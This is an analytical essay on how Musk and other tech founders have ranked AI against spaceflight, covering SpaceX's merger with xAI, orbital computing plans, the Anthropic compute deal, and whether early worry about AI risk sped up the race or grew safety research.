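When Musk told Isaacson in the spring of 2023 that AI made getting to Mars more pressing, he was deciding how to use his time. He said he had "only so many brain cycles" and wondered whether Twitter deserved many of them. His first answer was to launch Starship, the giant rocket that SpaceX is developing for Mars. His second was to make AI safe, and he added, "That's why I'm starting an AI company", referring to xAI. That March he had signed a Future of Life Institute letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months.

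In 2023, he treated going to Mars and building AI as two responses to the same danger. He had said in 2014 that AI would chase people to Mars, so their safety depended mostly on the second response. He planned to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which he thought would care about understanding the universe and would probably preserve people because they are an interesting part of it.

A machine's curiosity about people isn't very reassuring. Biologists are curious about fruit flies and kill them in huge numbers. A curious machine might also need only a few thousand people to study. Bostrom's point about instrumental goals applies to such a machine as much as to one that makes paperclips, because a machine built to understand the universe would have a use for more telescopes and computers. According to Isaacson, Musk also started xAI because he resented being left out of OpenAI after founding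 and funding it.

### Did Musk stop believing in Mars in 2024?

Thiel told Douthat that Musk had lost faith in Mars in 2024, though only as "a political project" and not as a technological one, according to Gizmodo's extract from the interview, in which Thiel also retold the story of the 2012 lunch. Mars was supposed to be an alternative to life under existing governments. Thiel said Musk had come to think that the "socialist" American government and "woke" AI would follow people there.

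Thiel seems to have inferred that Musk no longer believed in Mars, rather than heard it from him. By Thiel's account, Musk said over dinner that "there's nowhere to go", and Thiel worked out what this implied about Mars two hours later, at home. In the transcript excerpted by New Savanna (2025), Douthat immediately objected that Musk might still believe in Mars but have decided he needed to win some political battles first.

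Musk's later statements fit Douthat's reading better. In May 2025 he told Fox News that colonising Mars was essential to the long-term survival of civilisation, as UnHerd (2025) noted when reporting Thiel's claim. That December, on a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, he put multiplanetary life in his "evolutionary hall of fame", roughly what he had told the Henry Ford museum in 2008. Thiel may be right that Musk no longer sees Mars as an escape from politics or AI, but most of the other disasters on Musk's old list would still be reasons to go.

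### Why SpaceX bought xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to *xAI Blasts Off*. Musk, who ran both companies, argued in his memo on the merger that AI needs more electricity than Earth can easily supply, and that within two or three years space would be the cheapest place to run it. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that the income from data centres in orbit would then "fund and enable" bases on the Moon.

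The engineering case starts with SpaceX's claim that solar panels in space can generate more than five times as much energy per unit of area as panels on the ground, because they avoid night and weather. Telecompetitor reports that Musk plans to launch satellites that carry 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton. Launching a million tons a year would therefore add 100 gigawatts a year.

By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had put a total of about 7,400 tons into orbit. The plan requires about 135 times that amount every year. At 100 tons per Starship, that would take 10,000 launches a year, or more than one an hour. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) reports that Musk expected orbital AI capacity to exceed capacity on the ground within five years. SpaceX expects to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest, which would leave about three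 years to meet his prediction. The company warns investors in its prospectus that the idea may never make money.

If it does work, it would help with Mars. Musk's 2014 figures for a self-sustaining city implied around 100,000 trips by a giant spaceship, and a fleet that flew 10,000 times a year would match that number in a decade. (Flights to Mars are harder, and need refuelling in orbit, so the comparison is generous.)

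The companies also had a simpler, financial reason to merge. The AI business, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was very profitable, and SpaceX was about to raise a lot of money from public investors.

The prospectus also contains a new argument about urgency. In 2023 the argument was that Mars was urgent because AI might destroy civilisation on Earth. SpaceX now says that the AI era "intensifies the urgency of our mission" because AI can speed up space exploration and needs enormous amounts of energy. The company still argues that civilisation needs a backup beyond Earth, citing the dinosaurs as a warning. But if most of the world's AI ends up running on SpaceX satellites, Musk will have put AI in space himself, making Hassabis's question of whether it could follow people there out of date.

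### The Moon comes first

Six days after the merger, Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought it might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for a city on Mars. A little over a year earlier, he had called the Moon a "distraction" (Foust, 2026, *Musk says SpaceX focus is on the moon rather than Mars*).

His reason was that engineers can learn from their mistakes much faster on the Moon. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, while the planets line up for Mars only every 26 months and the trip takes six months (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority* (2026) quotes the post). He had planned to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. The first flights were now five to seven years away.

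This is a sensible way to learn how to build a city off Earth, but it makes the backup against AI even weaker. Sandberg's case for distance depended on long journeys and slow communication, but a ship reaches the Moon in two days and a radio signal gets there in little more than a second.

AI may have influenced the choice too. SpaceX says a lunar base would allow "terawatt-scale" growth in computing each year, ten times what Musk hopes to launch from Earth at first. In August 2026 he described robots that would manufacture things on the Moon and build a "mass accelerator" to throw them into space without rockets. He admitted it sounded "totally nuts", Fortune (2026) reports. But Starship's test programme had fallen behind schedule, and SpaceX had not yet shown it could transfer fuel between ships in orbit, which a trip to Mars requires, so it would probably have missed the 2026 launch window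 whatever Musk thought about AI.

### Renting computers to Anthropic

SpaceX's AI business currently makes much of its money by supplying a competitor with computing power on the ground. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced on 6 May 2026 that Anthropic would use Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic badly needed the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

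Under the terms in the prospectus, Anthropic gets about 325,000 chips across Colossus and its successor, Colossus II. It pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. That comes to $15 billion a year, and a little under $45 billion in all if the contracts run to the end. After the first three months, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data.

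At that price, Anthropic pays SpaceX as much in ten or eleven weeks as SpaceX spent on Starship research in all of 2025. Anthropic also "expressed interest" in using several gigawatts of computing power in orbit, which is not a commitment.

The deal is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk started an AI company because he wanted to be the one to make AI safe. Anthropic's Claude competes with xAI's chatbot, Grok, and computing capacity used for one isn't available for the other. SpaceX says it has enough for both. If so, Musk gave up little by renting out the spare capacity, but he had also built far more than Grok needed.

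### Does AI pay for the rockets?

In 2025 the money flowed the other way. SpaceX's prospectus divides the company into three parts, with xAI's earlier results included:

| 2025, in billions of dollars | Space | Connectivity (mostly Starlink) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.1 | 11.4 | 3.2 |
| Operating profit or loss | −0.7 | 4.4 | −6.4 |
| Capital spending | 3.8 | 4.2 | 12.7 |

Starlink earned enough to cover about two thirds of what the AI business lost, so its customers were in effect helping to fund Grok.

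By the third quarter of 2026, AI had become SpaceX's biggest business by revenue. The AI business, renamed "Super Intelligence", had nearly tripled its revenue in three months to $7.56 billion, compared with $5.25 billion for connectivity and $1.77 billion for space (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). Anthropic's fee alone would account for about half of the AI revenue. But the AI business also spent $16.4 billion, more than twice its revenue, on data centres and equipment that quarter (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026).

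AI doesn't pay for spaceflight yet. SpaceX's capital spending of $19.6 billion was well above its revenue of $14.6 billion, and investors and lenders have to cover the gap. The company expected its share sale to bring in about $74 billion, which would last less than a year at that rate of spending. It listed AI computing first and rockets second among its uses for the money.

Rockets don't do much for AI yet either, since every chip that Anthropic rents is on Earth. Spaceflight mainly helps AI by making SpaceX profitable and exciting enough to raise money. That could change if the orbital data centres work, because each business would then need the other.

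The figures understate the rockets' importance. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that space was already the smallest of the three parts in the second quarter, with 38 launches. But only ten of those were for outside customers, and most of what the other launches earn is counted as Starlink revenue.

### Musk's own timetable

In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that AI might surpass the sum of all human intelligence within five years, and that he thought people would no longer be in control in ten (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He said the subject could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a day, and that he had decided to "look on the bright side". He had been more fatalistic a year earlier, when he said he wanted to be around to see the outcome even if it was bad for humanity (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025).

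Musk was as firm about Mars as ever. He holds more than 80% of SpaceX's votes, and said this control was meant to ensure that the company builds its colony there even if that hurts short-term profits (The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*).

These views don't fit together well. If people lose control by about 2036, and a city on Mars takes until at least 2046, then AI will decide whether anyone finishes the city, not Musk's votes. By his own dates, the most useful thing he could do for Mars is make sure the AI that takes over wants people to go there. He could answer that he isn't certain of his forecast, and that his votes matter if it's wrong. He has also been wrong about dates for both AI and Mars before. But someone who really expected people to lose control in ten years should care more about AI than about anything he planned to build a decade after that.

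Musk made one proposal for the shorter term. Leading labs, including Chinese ones, would get a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release and would report any dangers to the American and Chinese governments. He built on an idea from Hassabis, who wanted the American government to set up a body through which the industry would test its own models. Musk said he would even talk to Altman if he had to.

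### The other founders

Hassabis has changed his ranking least. He never started a space company, and he still expects AGI to advance spaceflight along with every other field. In June 2025 he told *Wired* that if AGI goes well, people will travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, starting around 2030.

Altman has also stayed with AI, and he seems to have had it in mind when he looked into rockets. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that he had explored a deal with the rocket startup Stoke Space while he was talking about data centres in orbit. The talks did not lead to a deal.

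Tallinn, who feared AI, signed the same 2023 letter as Musk and has kept funding work on existential risk. In 2021 he also led the first large funding round for Anthropic, which now pays a rocket company.

Thiel funded AI research before almost anyone else in the group, but now sounds the least impressed by it. He told Douthat that AI was probably about as big as the internet was in the late 1990s, which is far short of the last invention people ever need to make. The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025) quotes him in its title. His view is fairly consistent with his fear in 2009 that the future would arrive too slowly.

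Jeff Bezos ranked space first, for reasons that differed from Musk's. In 2018 he called his rocket company, Blue Origin, the most important work he was doing. He dislikes the idea of a backup planet and wants to move heavy industry off Earth so that people can keep living here. Hassabis's objection that AI could follow people to Mars doesn't affect that plan. Bezos is still pursuing spaceflight, and Blue Origin won a NASA contract for a Moon lander in 2023. But in November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that he had also become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company with $6.2 billion in funding.

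### What spending can show

AI took 61% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 and 84% in the third quarter of 2026. Judged by spending alone, Musk ranks AI far above Mars, but spending depends on what money can buy as well as on what the spender values. Suppose another billion dollars would bring a Martian city forward by only a week, because Starship has to work first, while a billion dollars of chips would earn $300 million a year. Someone who cared only about Mars would buy the chips and save the income to spend on Mars later.

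Choices between AI and spaceflight are better evidence of how the founders rank them, but there have been few. In February 2026 Musk postponed his plans for Mars, though Starship's delays would probably have forced him to. His share awards are also weak evidence. He would get a billion shares for the Martian city and only 302 million for data centres beyond Earth that deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, many times the world's current electricity use. The difference seems to favour Mars, but he may not live to meet either condition. He can already vote all of those shares, though he would control the company without them.

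The clearest test will come if AI starts to make more money than it consumes. If Musk then spends the surplus on ships to Mars rather than on more data centres, it will be easier to believe that AI was a means of getting there all along.

Spending on AI also can't show whether the spender fears it. A data centre looks the same in the accounts whether its owner built it to make AI safe, as Musk told Isaacson he would, or to rent it to Anthropic.

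## Did the early concern make AI safer or speed up the race?

OpenAI began because Musk and Altman didn't want Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic began when a group of researchers left OpenAI. In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that these steps had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He was probably right. But the people who worried early also funded much of the research on AI safety, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

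The early concern of Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Altman sped up the race if it made advanced AI arrive sooner or led companies to build it less carefully. Good evidence of this would be a laboratory that nobody else would have started, a result that no rival was close to, or a product that a company rushed out because of a competitor.

The early concern made AI safer if a catastrophe is now less likely than it would otherwise have been. Evidence for this would include safety researchers who would otherwise have done something else, safety methods that companies use, and decisions that a less worried company would have made differently.

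The early concern could have both made AI safer and sped up the race. Judging either effect requires estimating what would have happened if a given person or organisation had not acted. A long list of safety papers is weak evidence of a benefit if the same people would have written them anyway, and a laboratory's fast progress is weak evidence that it sped up the race if another laboratory was only a month behind.

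### The labs that worried people started

Investors who had heard the warnings about AI funded DeepMind in its first years, and it might not have found money elsewhere. The *Book review* of Mallaby's biography on the economics blog Digitopoly notes that Britain's public research funders gave Hassabis nothing, and that few London financiers had the patience for such a strange venture.

OpenAI's founders created it in 2015 as a nonprofit rival to Google, to keep AGI away from that company. According to a passage from Mallaby in LessWrong's *Book review*, Hassabis felt that Musk and Hoffman had double-crossed him by using what they heard about DeepMind's plans at the safety board's meeting at SpaceX. After Musk left OpenAI in 2018, Altman needed new money quickly. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, which gave another large company a way into the race.

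Anthropic came out of the arguments over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Metz and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, who was leading OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3, thought Microsoft's money was making the lab too commercial. Five people told them that he and others asked the board to remove Altman, and left when this failed. About 15 engineers and scientists founded Anthropic in 2021.

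The journalist Karen Hao puts more weight on trust. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), she writes that Amodei took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation very seriously, so he saw Altman's apparent habit of telling people what they wanted to hear as a danger to humanity, where others might have seen an ordinary fault. Musk also says that Anthropic's founders had lost trust in Altman, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), though Musk is hardly neutral about Altman.

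The two companies have described a calmer parting. OpenAI said in December 2020 that Amodei and some colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus more on research and less on products. In 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that they had not left over the Microsoft deal or because they disliked selling AI, since he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to do it, and that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you could try your own.

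These accounts overlap more than they conflict, since people who distrust their boss will also distrust how he handles a billion-dollar deal. But Amodei has a reason to play down the commercial part of the quarrel, because by 2023 Anthropic had itself accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

### How ChatGPT came out early

According to the LessWrong review, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022. OpenAI then released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar chatbot it had already built. Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

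This is the clearest case of early concern speeding up the race. Anthropic's founders wanted more caution and the company had not released a chatbot, yet its existence alone hurried OpenAI. Hao describes Amodei's approach as developing AI quickly while holding back its adoption. That can work for a company without close rivals, but waiting gains very little time once there is one.

According to Hao, several parts of OpenAI's commercial success also began as safety projects. One was the study of scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Another was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. This method helped turn a program that only continued a text into an assistant that did what its user asked.

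This case is hard to judge. A model that follows instructions is safer than one that ignores them, and it is also much easier to sell. According to Hao, many safety-minded researchers felt that Altman had twisted their work into something opposed to their values. But a safety method that nobody wanted to use would have made no one safer, so some of this was probably unavoidable.

### Would companies have raced anyway?

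The best evidence that companies would have raced without the early concern about safety is the 2012 auction in which Google won Hinton and his two students for $44 million. Metz and colleagues reconstruct the bidding from documents. DeepMind, the only bidder whose founders talked about the danger of AI, dropped out quickly. The others raised the price to $20 million and then $25 million. Microsoft gave up as the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million, and gave up again. Baidu and Google were still raising their bids when Hinton stopped the auction.

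At the time of the bidding, OpenAI did not exist and Musk had not begun his public warnings. None of the three companies that stayed in was bidding to make AI safe. One of the last two bidders was Chinese, so it is also hard to argue that the founders' quarrels in California caused the whole contest.

The founders did not contribute to the research that set off the auction either. Hinton's group trained its network on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures assembled by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The Digitopoly reviewer notes that the US National Science Foundation gave her half a million dollars in 2009, when no one else would. In 2017 researchers at Google, outside DeepMind, invented the transformer, the design that OpenAI used for GPT-3. According to AI Impacts, investors were putting about $5 billion a year into AI startups by 2016, and that amount was growing by around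 50% a year.

The bidders, however, wanted better software for recognising pictures and speech. The auction shows that companies would have paid heavily for deep learning in any case, but not that several of them would have set out to build AGI. In 2012 DeepMind was unusual in having that aim, and OpenAI became the second well-funded lab to announce it.

Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and thinks much of Mallaby's own material shows Altman and Musk triggering a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. The reviewer adds that nuclear non-proliferation treaties prove countries can cooperate even when they are more hostile than America and China are now.

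The treaty comparison is only partly convincing because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, earns money for the companies that build it. But the reviewer is right to ask when the race became inevitable. A review in The Wire, an Indian news site, describes the race as "essentially ungovernable" by 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek had shown that it could compete. The race might still have been avoidable in 2015, when perhaps two or three groups were aiming at AGI.

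### How many years did the founders move?

Any answer is a guess, but without OpenAI, Google would probably have built something like GPT-3 at most a year or two later. Google had developed the transformer by 2017. In January 2020, some months before OpenAI released GPT-3, Google described a fluent chatbot called Meena, which it did not release to the public.

OpenAI probably had a larger effect on when the public got to use such systems. Google rushed out its chatbot Bard only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and three months after that release Google's shares had fallen 11%. Google earns most of its money from search, so it had good reasons not to release a chatbot. Without ChatGPT, it might have waited another two or three years, until a startup or a Chinese company forced it to act.

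DeepMind's effect is harder to date. Metz and colleagues write that most researchers had expected a program to need another ten years to play Go as well as AlphaGo did in 2016. AlphaGo's victory drew a lot of attention to the field. But around 2019, according to the LessWrong review, DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with size and fell behind for a while, so its work didn't lead most directly to ChatGPT.

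The founders plausibly brought advanced AI forward by one to three years. Five years would be surprising, because without them Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Facebook would all have had to ignore for five years something their own researchers were already working on.

Musk seems to hold two views about this. He told The Economist that founding OpenAI had accelerated AI, then immediately added that "all roads lead to acceleration". If so, OpenAI can't have made much difference. He could mean that OpenAI changed when the outcome arrives, but not the outcome itself. That position is reasonable, but it is also convenient for him because it excuses both OpenAI and his decision to "join the club" with xAI. The Economist observes in its article about the interview that his new optimism conveniently serves his interests.

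### How much did AI safety grow?

The figures below come from several sources that measure different things, so they show the rough scale only.

| Year | Money for AI safety | People working on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | – |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | At most 30 |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | – |
| 2022 | Over $100 million | About 400 |
| 2025 | About $570 million | About 1,100 |
| 2026 | About $1.9 billion (expected) | – |

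AI Impacts estimated the spending for 2014 to 2016, including rough figures for companies. The 2015 headcount is a guess from memory by someone who was around the field at the time. Hao gives the 2022 funding figure. The last two totals add up the figures for the thirteen funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). These totals include some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

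The later headcounts come from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, whose compiler visited organisations' websites and guessed. One commenter, who works at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant problems. The list also includes Apart Research twice. But others complained that it misses many academics who work on safety without using the label, which is probably the bigger error.

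Among the early donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz caused much of this growth, and Thiel caused little of it. Thiel appears to have last given to the field in 2015, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Tallinn is providing $34.1 million of the 2026 main round of his Survival and Flourishing Fund, nearly 20 times what the whole field spent in 2014. Moskovitz and Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Together, Coefficient and Tallinn's fund account for nearly four fifths of the 2025 total.

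In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving writes that it committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Staff time is now the programme's main limit. In 2014 a donor could reasonably think that the field lacked money, but that is no longer the main problem.

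Some of the growth in safety funding is a result of the race. Coefficient says it is hurrying partly because AI has improved so fast. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, gets its wealth from a large stake in OpenAI. If the race had been slower, the field would have had more time but probably less money.

### What did the researchers change?

The leading labs hired only a handful of safety researchers early on. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four working full time at the end of 2016, most of whom had just arrived, and that OpenAI and Google's other main AI group had about one each. Several had moved from nonprofits, which could raise the cost of their work tenfold without changing what they did, so company spending exaggerates the gain. For 2025, the field growth analysis lists about 40 technical safety researchers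 at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which commenters think is too low. The largest technical group on the list, with 50 researchers, is part of the British government.

Several people who received the first grants in 2015 now lead research groups. Paul Christiano went on to work on learning from human feedback at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes Owain Evans's project on inferring what people want from choices that are often impulsive or inconsistent. Evans now runs a group called Truthful AI. Jacob Steinhardt, who won a grant for a summer school, now has a research group of about nine people.

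The grant recipients would probably have worked on safety anyway, since most of them already cared about it. The grants' effect on everyone else may matter more. Open Philanthropy thought the programme had made AI safety look more legitimate to researchers in neighbouring fields. It gives the example of an official at the National Science Foundation who contacted Stuart Russell, partly because of the 2015 open letter. Russell then got language similar to the letter's into one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

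The founders had much less success with institutions. In its review of Mallaby, The Wire finds that every attempt at governance he describes failed, from DeepMind's health panel to OpenAI's nonprofit board. OpenAI's board had far more power than DeepMind's safety board because it could fire the chief executive. It tried to fire Altman in November 2023, saying it could no longer trust him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors objected, employees threatened to leave with him, and the board backed down after five days. Hassabis has also given up on formal mechanisms and now hopes to be present when people make the important decisions.

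### Was the extra research worth the lost time?

Suppose the number of safety researchers grows by a constant 21% a year, the field growth analysis's estimate for technical researchers. If the early concern made AGI arrive two years sooner, the field would lose its two biggest years, and the total work it does before AGI would fall to 68% (1 ÷ 1.21²) of what it would otherwise have been. To make up for that, the early concern would need to have made the field about 46% larger. The figure is 77% for three lost years and about 160% for five.

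By this standard the early concern may well have done more good than harm. Without Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Puerto Rico conference, the field would probably be well under two thirds of its current size. New donors would no doubt have appeared after ChatGPT, but they would have found few experienced people to fund.

The calculation favors the founders, though. It counts only researchers, but governments and the public also lost time to prepare, and nothing the founders funded makes up for that. It also treats a year of research in 2016 as equal to a year in 2025, although much of the early work concerned machines quite unlike the ones companies built. And when companies compete closely, they are more likely to ignore existing safety research.

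Funding for AI development also grew much faster than funding for safety. Tallinn said in 2015 that building advanced AI is like launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to "maximize acceleration" and steering matters once it picks up speed. In 2016, investment in AI startups was about 750 times what the field spent on safety. In one quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI business alone spent about nine times what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in the whole year.

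### Did talk of extinction serve the founders?

Some critics reject the terms of this debate. Hao argues that the people she calls Doomers, who want to slow AI down, and Boomers, who want to speed it up, are "preaching from the same bible". She says both treat AGI as nearly certain and claim the moral authority to control its development themselves.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to what they call the "TESCREAL bundle", a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They think these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and they argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do now, especially to marginalised people. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker treats superintelligence and cities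 on Mars as two versions of the same fantasy, which lets billionaires present their own power as the way to save humanity.

The charge about power fits the lab founders quite well. In June 2015 Altman proposed letting five people decide how to use the first AGI, and two years later Musk wanted a majority of OpenAI's shares. The charge fits Tallinn much less well. According to Manifund, his fund's priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. These measures would restrict Anthropic, whose first large funding round he led.

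A bad motive wouldn't make the warnings false, either, and neither would a bad origin. Good's argument about machines designing better machines is only as sound as its steps, whatever one thinks of the people who later liked it. Gebru and Torres are more persuasive when they argue that engineers can test a system built for one defined purpose but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can write down what it should do. Russell and his co-authors raised nearly the same worry in 2015, when they asked how anyone could be sure of having specified the right system. Becker's doubts about Mars have held up better than his doubts about AI.

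Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people published in 2025. People who read headlines about catastrophic AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and present harms still concerned them more. Researchers don't seem distracted either, since only 3% of those in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their main worry. These results don't cover legislators, who have limited time and hear often from the heads of AI companies.

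The Wire also fairly criticizes Mallaby for saying little about the writers and artists whose work trained these systems, or about the human reviewers who shape how the models behave. Learning from human feedback, which began as a safety project, depends on those reviewers.
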